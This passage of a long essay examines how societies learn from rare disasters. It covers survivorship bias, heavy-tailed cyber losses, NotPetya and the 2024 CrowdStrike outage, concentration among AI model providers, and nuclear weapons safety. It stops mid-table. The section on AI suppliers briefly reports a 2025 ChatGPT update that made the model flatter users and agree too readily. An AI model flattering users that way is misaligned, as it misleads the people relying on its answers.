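The disagreement is about whether people should count their own survival as evidence. Suppose they first take it for granted and consider themselves equally likely to be on either kind of planet. A clean record is then almost no evidence of which kind they are on, because 91 percent of the surviving dangerous planets have one, compared with 99.5 percent of the surviving safer planets. Thomas objects that this starting point ignores evidence, since 955 of the safer planets still have people and only 550 of the dangerous ones do. Thomas seems right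 to me about this example, though philosophers disagree about when someone's own existence can count as evidence.

The dispute matters most for disasters that would kill nearly everyone. If humanity had a 90 percent chance of surviving the eruption, the factor of 5.5 would shrink to 1.06.

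## How large can cyber losses become?

No cyber attack has come close to killing the people who would record it, so the record of cyber losses does not have the survivorship bias that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom describe. The record is still limited because victims hide attacks, researchers disagree about what an attack cost, and the commercial internet is only about thirty years old. Even so, losses look heavy-tailed on most of the measures researchers have tried. The most expensive incident so far cost about $73 billion by a generous estimate, less than the worst hurricanes and earthquakes of the past twenty years. Estimating how much larger a future loss could be requires extrapolating beyond the available data.

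### Counting stolen identities

The best data cover stolen personal information, partly because every American state now requires organisations to report breaches. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) covers 956 breaches between 2000 and November 2008, most of them in the United States, and measures each by the number of identities stolen, such as credit card or social security numbers. Above about 70,000 identities, the sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1. A breach ten times larger is therefore only about five times rarer, and because the exponent is below 1, the distribution's average is infinite. The pattern was the same for businesses, universities, government agencies and medical institutions, and it stayed the same when the number of breaches levelled off in 2006.

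With such a heavy tail, the longer people keep records, the larger the biggest breach is likely to be. Maillart and Sornette calculate that the total number of stolen identities grows as time to the power of 1.4, so doubling the period multiplies the total by about 2.6, even if breaches become no more frequent. The internet would seem to be getting more dangerous even though the underlying risk was the same.

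Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, tested whether breach size has a ceiling, using 619 breaches of more than 50,000 identities between 2007 and April 2015. A power law with a ceiling fitted much better than one without. They estimated the ceiling at about 200 million identities and expected it to grow by half within five years. Below the ceiling, the tail had become heavier, with the exponent falling from 0.57 to 0.37. The ceiling makes the average finite, at roughly 6 million identities per large breach.

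Disclosed breaches exceeded the estimated ceiling within a year. In September 2016 Yahoo reported that intruders had taken data on 500 million accounts, and in 2017 it raised its count for another breach to 3 billion, fifteen times the ceiling. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette point out in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) that the largest possible breach depends on the largest existing store of data. So a ceiling exists, but it rises as companies collect more data. The 2016 estimate had stayed close to the largest breaches then on record.

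Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette also cite an analysis in which the cost of a breach grows more slowly than the number of identities, as that number to the power of 0.76, so a breach ten times larger costs about 5.8 times as much. If this held for the largest breaches, a tail exponent of 0.7 for identities would become about 0.92 for cost (0.7/0.76), which is still below 1. But the analysis covered breaches of up to about 100,000 identities, and the heavy tail is only beginning at that size.

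### Twenty-four catastrophes since 1998

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) collects published cost estimates for 24 cyber events between 1998 and 2024 that each hit many victims directly and cost at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, and 82 percent of that came from 1998 to 2004, the era of email worms such as ILOVEYOU and MyDoom. No event since 2009 has reached the list's average of $14.8 billion. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, or $636 billion according to Johansmeyer's lecture slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026). Johansmeyer concludes that societies can absorb cyber catastrophes and should put more effort into recovering from them.

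The estimates behind the list are weak, as Johansmeyer admits. Ten of the 24 events have only one estimate or several identical ones, probably copied from one another. Many of the estimates come from popular articles about the worst viruses in history. The published estimates in this table are not adjusted for inflation.

| Event | Published estimates | Johansmeyer's figure, 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
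| Chernobyl virus, 1998 | $250 million to "several billion" | $2.3 billion |
| SoBig, 2003 | $30 billion to $37.1 billion | $73 billion |
| MyDoom, 2004 | $4 billion to $38.5 billion | $72.8 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $3 billion to $57 billion | $13 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | $1 billion to $15.8 billion | $1 billion |

Johansmeyer calls the choice for the Chernobyl virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". The inflation adjustment also nearly doubles the 2003 figures, but American consumer prices rose by about 75 percent between 2003 and 2025.

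Most of these errors probably make the losses look too large, since security firms and popular websites gain from alarming figures. That supports Johansmeyer's claim that past cyber catastrophes were modest, but undermines the claim that they have become much smaller, because the apparent decline depends on the early estimates. SoBig and MyDoom make up 41 percent of the total, and Johansmeyer chose the high figures for both because they agreed with those of mi2g, a security consultancy that critics accused of spreading fear. The record is also short. By the 3/n rule, 27 years without a $200 billion event rule out only a yearly risk of such an event above about 11 percent.

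### Counting insurance claims

Few records of cyber incidents include a usable figure for money lost. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) could use only 3,792 of the 132,126 events in a commercial database, because the rest lacked either a loss figure or basic facts about the company. Insurance claims understate the damage. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports that only 2.5 percent of large companies' claims exceeded $22 million, while some major attacks cost up to 140 times that amount. The comparison comes from Cyberwrite, which sells loss models to insurers.

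Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, avoided the problem by counting victims instead of dollars. They used a language model to read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each, from over 5,000 claims. They checked 600 of the model's labels by hand and found four mistakes. They measured each event by the number of organisations that claimed, giving more weight to years with fewer claims.

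Four events from Johansmeyer's list fall in this period:

- the theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit
- the attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments
- the attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers
- the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024.

All four were among the ten largest events by number of victims. Three ranked first to third and the other, CDK Global, ranked seventh, so the number of victims is a rough guide to cost.

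Henderson and colleagues found a density exponent of 1.74, which gives a tail exponent of 0.74, so events ten times larger are about 5.5 times rarer. Because of a misprint, the paper's formula raises 10 to the power of −1.74, which would make larger events 55 times rarer, but the printed answer of 5.5 comes from the correct exponent, −0.74.

They then drew 10,000 random samples from their events, fitted a power law to each, and calculated how often larger events should happen. The dollar figures assume that MOVEit, the largest event by number of victims, cost $2 billion and that cost rises in proportion to victims.

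| Size compared with MOVEit | Assumed loss | Average years between events | Standard deviation, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10 | $20 billion | 28 | 40 |
| 100 | $200 billion | 206 | 621 |
| 1,000 | $2 trillion | 906 | 4,486 |

The estimate of 206 years is very uncertain, with a standard deviation three times as large. It is also probably too reassuring, because the average is pulled up by some random samples that suggest a much thinner tail and therefore an enormous wait. The best-fitting exponent alone gives about 127 years (4.2 × 100^0.74). Planning for such an event requires its yearly chance, and the average chance across the samples must be higher than 1 in 206, because the longest waits greatly raise the average wait but add almost nothing to the average chance.

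The claims cannot show whether the power law continues that far. A log-normal curve and a power law with a cutoff, which makes very large events much rarer, both fitted slightly but not significantly better than the plain power law. Henderson and colleagues kept the plain version because they wanted a worst case. Even this worst case predicts only one event ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, while Johansmeyer's list has ten events of at least $10 billion since 1998. Seven of these happened before 2005, so the internet may have become safer, the early estimates may be too high, or both.

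### The assumed ceiling sets the average

With a tail exponent of 0.74, expected loss is infinite unless something limits the size of events. Events ten times larger are only about 5.5 times rarer, so each tenfold band of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much to the expected loss as the band below it. Raising the assumed ceiling tenfold therefore raises the expected loss by roughly 80 percent. About 45 percent of the expected loss comes from events within a factor of ten of the ceiling. If the ceiling is $1 trillion or more, all of those events are larger than any in the record.

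Johansmeyer cites two very high loss scenarios from Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace. In 2023 Lloyd's estimated that a broad attack on the financial system would cost the world $3.5 trillion over five years. In 2015 it estimated that an attack that blacked out the north-eastern United States would cost between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. Using the same claims data, an insurer that assumes losses cannot exceed $3.5 trillion will calculate about twice the expected loss of one that assumes a $200 billion limit.

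Johansmeyer finds such predictions hard to credit because they extrapolate so far from so little data. Henderson and colleagues cite a study by other modellers with much lower figures, between $0.7 billion and $35 billion across six extreme scenarios. On Henderson and colleagues' own curve, an event costing $3.5 trillion would happen about once in a thousand years, but that forecast depends on the same tail that five years of claims cannot confirm.

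Even the $3.5 trillion scenario would be bounded harm for the world. The loss equals about 3 percent of one year's world output but would be spread over five years, whereas the Covid-19 pandemic cut world output by about 3 percent in 2020 alone. A single country that lost its payments or electricity for weeks could suffer far more, and a dollar figure does not include deaths in hospitals without power.

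### What spread NotPetya, and what stopped it

NotPetya is the most expensive cyber event since 2009 on Johansmeyer's list. In June 2017 attackers spread it by hijacking the automatic updates of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The malware looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying.

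Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by exploiting a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. It also stole administrators' passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to computers that had the patch. Multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, so the malware reached the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others. It affected at least 65 countries. The damage spread so widely because firms shared a supplier and an operating system and had few barriers inside their networks.

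NotPetya stopped spreading for several reasons. It searched for new victims mainly on networks it had already entered and did not scan the whole internet, so it never reached most firms with no connection to an infected network. Henderson and colleagues note that unaffected companies switched off their computers by hand as news of the attack spread. NotPetya also infected only Windows, so phones, Macs and Linux servers kept working.

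The attack also destroyed data but left the machines intact. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. It was almost unable to do this because NotPetya had wiped nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack.

These limits depended on how the attackers had designed NotPetya and on some luck. An attack that stayed hidden until it had also reached the backups, or that damaged the machines themselves, would have left firms less time to disconnect and made recovery harder. The $10 billion cost, about $13 billion today, is therefore poor evidence of the maximum damage such an attack could cause.

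### Systemic events in 2025 and 2026

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025 hit one company directly, but its suppliers' sales stopped when its factories did. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades cyber events, estimates that the attack affected more than 5,000 UK organisations and classes it as a systemic event of category 3 out of 5. The attack cost more than any event since 2017 on Johansmeyer's list, which excludes it because it had only one direct victim. A list of events with many direct victims can therefore miss some of the largest losses.

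The Microsoft 365 outage of 12–14 November 2026 affected far more organisations at much lower cost. Microsoft (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in Windows that appeared only when three normal conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email servers' gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Häfele expected this kind of failure when engineers combine parts they have tested separately. Actuarial Post's *Less than $100m estimated losses from Microsoft outage* reports that email failed in more than 70 countries and that severe disruption lasted about 18 hours.

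*Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) reports estimates of the insured losses from under $100 million, by the analytics firm CyberCube, to $700 million, by the broker Acrisure. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports a range that reaches $1 billion. CyberCube expects low losses because firms could switch to other ways of communicating, nobody reported corrupted data, and most businesses do not need email to complete a sale.

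The data on breaches have not become much more reliable. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) describes an April attack on Canvas, an education platform, that made up nearly 80 percent of the exposures one American nonprofit recorded in the first half of 2026. The attackers put the number of people exposed at 275 million, but public filings confirm about 18,400. Fitting a tail to this year's breaches will give very different results depending on which number is used.

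### How far is cyber a precedent for harm from AI?

Cyber incidents are a good precedent for failures in widely used AI systems. A flaw in a popular model, like a flaw in Windows, would be present in every copy, so the size of the incident would depend on how many organisations relied on the model and how easily they could work without it. Losses from such failures are also likely to be heavy-tailed, and the largest possible loss is likely to grow as more organisations adopt the same few models.

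The limits that contained NotPetya may be weaker against AI-assisted attacks. During NotPetya, companies had time to hear the news and switch off their computers. According to figures from the security firm CrowdStrike that Stevenson quotes, intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to start moving through a victim's systems, 65 percent faster than in 2024. Poireault (2026) reports in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* that the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it highly likely that ransomware attacks on the country's critical infrastructure will use AI-powered malware by 2028.

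Most attacks do not yet look like this. *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses* (Hinton, 2026) reports the centre's finding that 88 percent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing, and that recent state-backed attacks mostly exploited known flaws. The claims data used by Henderson and colleagues end in 2024, so their forecast assumes that attackers and defenders will remain about as well matched as they were then. AI could shift that balance in either direction, since defenders can also use it to find and fix flaws.

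Cyber incidents are a much poorer precedent for AI harms outside computers. Maersk recovered in ten days because its machines still worked and one copy of the data survived. If an AI system helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, nobody could undo the deaths, and switching off the computers would not stop the disease from spreading.

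## What did the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage show?

On 19 July 2024, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed because the American security company CrowdStrike had sent them the same faulty file, not because of an attack. CrowdStrike published a detailed account of the cause within three weeks, so the outage shows more clearly than most cyber incidents how one supplier's mistake can affect thousands of organisations at once.

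### How one file crashed the computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, runs on customers' computers and monitors them for signs of an attack. Like many security products, it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running, but a failure in the kernel stops the whole computer.

CrowdStrike updated its Falcon software in two ways. It released new versions to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Between versions, it sent out small files of detection rules so that it could respond quickly to new methods of attack. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes these files as configuration data, not code. The company did not release them in stages, and customers could not delay them.

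CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule the company introduced in February 2024. Each rule had 21 fields to compare with values from the computer, but the software supplied only 20 values. This did no harm as long as the 21st field held a wildcard, which matches anything, because Falcon never had to look up a 21st value.

Every test before July used a wildcard for the 21st field. Engineers ran 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and CrowdStrike then sent customers four sets of rules in March and April, all without trouble. On 19 July it sent two more rules, one of which specified an actual value for the 21st field. A checking program passed both because its programmers had also assumed that 21 values would arrive. When Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows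 crashed.

The four earlier releases had worked without trouble, but none of them had used the part that failed, so they were no evidence that it was safe. The checking program contained the same mistake as the rules it was checking, so it did not catch the problem.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline throughout that period were unaffected. But Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so many of the computers that crashed did so again at every restart, before they could download the corrected file.

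Some affected computers recovered after a restart, especially on a wired network. Technicians had to start each of the others in a recovery mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they might first have to find its recovery key. For a cloud server, they could detach the disk, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and reattach the disk to the original server.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July. By 24 July more than 97 percent of Falcon's Windows installations were online again, and by 29 July about 99 percent were. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the crashed ones recovered.

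### What the outage cost

Parametrix, a company that insures businesses against cloud outages, estimated within days that the outage had caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), excluding Microsoft. Health care accounted for about $1.9 billion of this and banking for about $1.15 billion. The estimate came from a model, not from the companies' accounts.

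Lower figures usually measure something narrower, such as insured losses. CyberCube put insured losses worldwide at between $400 million and $1.5 billion. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, partly because policies usually pay only after an outage has lasted several hours. Some large claims succeeded. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), United is suing one insurer over a $5 million share of a claim that its other insurers paid.

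The claims data that Henderson and colleagues analysed imply that the outage cost less in total than the $2 billion they assumed for MOVEit, which had more victims. But companies whose computers came back within a few hours often had nothing to claim, so this method probably understates the cost of a short, widespread outage.

Delta Air Lines reported the largest loss of any company, about $500 million. It lost about $380 million in revenue and had $170 million in extra costs such as refunds and hotels, but saved $50 million on fuel. Parametrix had estimated a loss of $860 million for six airlines together. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026) reports that Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days and United about 1,500. Travel Weekly's *DOT ends inquiry of CrowdStrike crash that plagued Delta* adds that Delta had more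 than 10,000 delays. Both airlines used the same supplier and received the same file, so how well each could recover must explain much of the difference.

The best measurements of the effect on hospitals come from Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, who had already been scanning hospital networks from the internet before the outage. They reported in *JAMA Network Open* (2025) that 759 of 2,232 hospital networks (34 percent) lost at least one online service that day. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly involved in patient care, such as access to health records. Most services returned within six hours, but about 8 percent were down for more than two days.

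CrowdStrike called the study junk science. Its objection has some merit, because the scans could not show which networks ran Falcon, and a separate Microsoft cloud outage had begun the evening before. The study also did not measure harm to patients.

### What limited the harm

Several things kept the damage down, and CrowdStrike can take credit for only some of them.

CrowdStrike noticed the fault and withdrew the file in 78 minutes, which it could do because its own systems were still working. An attacker would have tried to disable those systems first. NotPetya, which also arrived through a supplier's updates, destroyed its victims' data. In July 2024 criminals could only exploit the confusion afterwards, for example by sending a fake recovery manual that installed password-stealing software.

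The data survived largely by luck. The faulty code read memory it should not have read, but did not write to it. A mistake that corrupted disks would have gone through the same release process to the same computers, and deleting one file would not have repaired the damage.

The timing also limited the harm. It was just after midnight in New York and just after five in the morning in London, so many office computers in America and Europe were switched off. Computers that run all night, such as those in hospitals and airports, were still exposed.

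Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, and Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the 8.5 million affected machines at less than one percent of all Windows machines. The harm was still broad because CrowdStrike's customers include many organisations that run critical services. Nobody had set a limit on how much of the economy could rely on one security product, so the extent of the harm depended partly on the market share CrowdStrike happened to have in 2024.

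### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike set out a correction for each step that had failed.

| What had gone wrong | Correction | Date in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the number of fields with the number of values | Automatic check when engineers build the software | 27 July |
| Falcon read the list without checking its length | Length check added | 25 July, general release due by 9 August |
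| Every test used a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests with a specific value in every field | Done by 6 August |
| The checking program was built for 21 values | New checks | Due by 19 August |
| Rules went to all customers at once | Staged release, with customers choosing when and where to install | Done by 6 August |

Only the last correction would protect customers against a different kind of mistake. In a staged release, the company sends an update to a small group of computers, waits to see what happens, and then either sends it to more computers or withdraws it. If the first group had included 1 percent of the computers that crashed, and the company had waited at least 78 minutes before sending the update to more, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. This is the gradual increase in scale that van de Poel recommends.

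CrowdStrike sends out rules quickly because attackers are already using the methods that the rules detect, so staged release leaves the last group to receive a rule exposed for longer. Staged release also works only for faults that appear quickly and in small groups. A fault that took a month to appear would reach every customer before anyone noticed it. And if most customers choose to install updates late, the few who go first take the risk for the rest.

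Microsoft has worked to limit the damage a faulty security product can do. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (Microsoft, 2025) announced a trial in which security products run outside the kernel, as ordinary programs do, so that a crash in one should leave Windows running. *What's next* (Microsoft, 2026) says that the system became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the outage. *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the move has begun. The new system reduces kernel use but does not end it. CrowdStrike argued in 2024 that a strong security product still needed some kernel access, partly to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do.

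### Who has paid

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, and CrowdStrike has sued Delta. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports Delta's complaint that CrowdStrike did not release the update in stages and installed it without Delta's knowledge or consent. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame the slow recovery on Delta's outdated systems and say Delta refused help.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed part of Delta's case against CrowdStrike but let the airline try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any damages in the single-digit millions. Courts often refuse to apply such caps to gross negligence,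 so Delta could recover far more if it proves that claim. The two sides were still gathering evidence when CrowdStrike (2026) filed its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026.

Other plaintiffs have had less success against CrowdStrike. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a passengers' suit on 20 May 2026, and a shareholders' suit failed in January. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026) reports that the US government closed its investigation of Delta in June without seeking penalties.

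CrowdStrike's own costs have been modest. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* reports costs of about $60 million for the year to January 2025 and $118 million for the following year, and the quarter to April 2026 added $18 million. The total of about $196 million is net of insurance and excludes CrowdStrike's concessions to customers, but it is well under half of what Delta alone says it lost. Unless Delta wins its lawsuit, most of the loss will stay with CrowdStrike's customers, their insurers and the passengers.

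### Are customers less dependent on CrowdStrike?

The corrections have almost certainly removed this defect, and staged release makes another accident on this scale much less likely. But the corrections have not made customers less dependent on CrowdStrike, whose revenue in the quarter to April 2026 was $1.39 billion, 26 percent more than a year earlier. An intruder who took control of its update system might be able to bypass staged release.

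It is reasonable for each customer to use one security product on all its computers. A company could put different products on two halves of its computers, so that one bad update would stop only half of them, but it would then pay for two products, train staff on both and expose two sets of flaws to attackers. A company that uses one product keeps the savings, while others bear part of the losses when many companies fail together. The market is therefore unlikely to reduce the concentration on its own.

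Moving security products out of the kernel makes a supplier's mistake less likely to crash the whole computer, whoever the supplier is. Customers can also prepare to recover without their supplier's help, as United's faster recovery than Delta's suggests.

### Three suppliers of AI models

AI is more concentrated than security software. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by an AI insurance company, finds that three providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products. A faulty update to one popular model could therefore reach many companies on the same day. It would reach all 80 percent only if the three providers shared the fault, for example by relying on the same cloud service.

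Repair should be easier than it was for Falcon. Most of these models run on the provider's own computers, so the provider can restore the old version for everyone without sending technicians to customers. Many providers also let customers stay on a specific dated version of a model for a while, and some customers can switch to a competitor.

Faults in AI models are harder to notice than a blue screen, because a model that gives slightly worse answers still seems to work. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good and did not stop the release, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In August and September 2025 three bugs made some of the answers from Anthropic's Claude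 models worse for several weeks, and Anthropic admitted that its usual evaluations had not caught the problem. Both faults lasted far longer than the 78 minutes for which CrowdStrike's faulty update was available.

The damage may also remain after the fault is fixed. An AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, can send payments, delete files or change a company's code. Restoring the old model stops further mistakes but does not undo those that thousands of agents have already made.

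## How have nuclear weapons been governed without learning from a nuclear war?

No government could undo a nuclear war the way a company can roll back a faulty AI model, and a large war might destroy the institutions that would have to learn from it. Governments have therefore learned from smaller events: the two bombs of 1945, about 2,000 test explosions, and a series of accidents, false alarms and crises. Where they had no event to learn from, they relied on calculation. This has taught them a lot about handling the weapons safely, but much less about how likely a nuclear war is.

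### What the bombs of 1945 could teach

Estimates of the deaths in Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan survived, and in 1950 researchers began tracking the health of about 120,000 people, most of them survivors of the bombs. Data on their illnesses still provide much of the evidence behind the world's radiation limits.

These lessons come from two small bombs, with the force of about 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT, used when only one country had nuclear weapons. Nobody has observed the effects of hundreds of cities burning in the same week. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history, an American air force officer and an astronomer studied in 1952 whether dust from a very large explosion could cool the Earth and found no appreciable chance of it. In 1983 other scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities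 could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. Researchers still disagree about how severe this "nuclear winter" would be, and a full test would require a nuclear war.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing more heat that might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure required. But when the scientists tested the bomb in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*.

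Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote out the full argument a year later. Fusion heats the air, while hot electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the heating outpaces the loss. They calculated both rates over a range of temperatures and found that the loss was always larger. Where they lacked data, they deliberately overestimated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse about as readily as their size allows.

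The 1946 report found that the margin of safety shrank at higher temperatures, and it recommended more work because its argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion rate, which was lower than the report had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. Seawater would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, a Soviet one in 1961, had a yield of 50 megatons.

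The calculation was right, but the people who approved the first test had a weaker version than the one that later settled the question. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the first test had carried more risk than a hydrogen bomb would, because the scientists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

It is also unclear what risk they would have accepted. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the test if the chance of destroying the world had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the 1946 report contains no probability and no results from which to derive one. Bethe said that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. Taken at face value, a three-in-a-million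 chance of killing about 2.3 billion people equals about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent argues that a policy consistent with ordinary radiation safety would require a risk below about one in a million billion a year.

### The calculation that was wrong

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) gives the expected explosive yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the expected yield as 6 to 7 megatons.

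For decades the accepted explanation was that the designers had counted only on the lithium-6, about 40 percent of the lithium in the bomb, and assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute nothing. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of whether a court should stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth, repeats this account from Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. They used it to show how a model can leave out something important.

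Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, show that the lithium-7 explanation is false. The designers did treat lithium-7 crudely. A paper published on the day of the test gave a rate for one of its reactions that was about one-seventh of the modern figure for the whole process. But when the Los Alamos scientists simulated the bomb with modern computer codes, lithium-7 contributed little to its force, and colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials behaved under extreme pressure, and they think nobody may ever fully understand the error. The general warning about incomplete models still holds, but for seventy years people drew it from a mistaken explanation.

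The planners also misjudged the fallout because an earlier test had misled them. In 1952 they had exploded Mike, a 10.4-megaton device about 46 times as powerful as the largest test before it. They had no experience of anything so large, so they considered whether it might cause a tsunami and evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. There was no tsunami, and they measured surprisingly little fallout, apparently because most of the debris had dispersed high in the atmosphere. Kunkle and Ristvet describe how the planners of the 1954 tests, who also had a smaller budget, concluded that they need not evacuate the neighbouring atolls. Like CrowdStrike's four harmless releases, Mike was poor evidence that the next test would be safe.

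Debris from the Bravo test came down much sooner than the Americans expected and fell on inhabited atolls, including Rongelap, 110 miles away. The Americans did not evacuate the islanders until two days later. They moved 236 islanders and 28 American servicemen. The fallout also contaminated the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat that had been 14 miles outside the official danger area. One of them died that September of a liver illness that the radiation may have made worse. The navy had drawn the danger area to keep spies away, not to protect health, and later made it ten times larger. Protests around the world helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which moved testing underground.

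To rule out ignition, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that the air would lose heat faster than it gained it, so they could exaggerate the danger at every step and still reach a clear answer. The Bravo designers had to predict the bomb's yield and could err in either direction. The safety planners could still have exaggerated the danger, by assuming a much larger explosion with most of its fallout nearby, and evacuated the atolls. They had taken that kind of care before Mike. The mistake was survivable because a bomb 2.5 times too powerful still damaged only one part of the Pacific, though it badly harmed the people who lived there.

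### Corrections after crises and accidents

Other reforms followed unplanned events. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, which opened that August. Their leaders first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

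Accidents ended the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air. From the early 1960s the United States kept some B-52s flying with hydrogen bombs at all times, so that a surprise attack could not destroy the whole fleet on the ground. In January 1966 one of these bombers collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the countryside. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to stop the flights, partly because missiles could now do the same job, but the air force objected and the government only reduced their number. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the sea ice. The United States ended routine flights with nuclear weapons almost immediately. As with the suitcase bombs on Air India 182 and Pan Am 103, the problem was fully corrected only after a second,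 similar disaster.

Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but an earlier accident had come closer to one. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of its arming steps. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1968 the Defense Department required that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion in new weapons be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Engineers have to infer such low probabilities from tests of the parts, as Häfele's reactor designers did.

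The decision to put locks on warheads was not prompted by an accident. In December 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with very few American guards. The weapons laboratories already had a design for a coded lock, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for the nuclear weapons in Europe.

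Each false alarm also had a cause that somebody could fix:

| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
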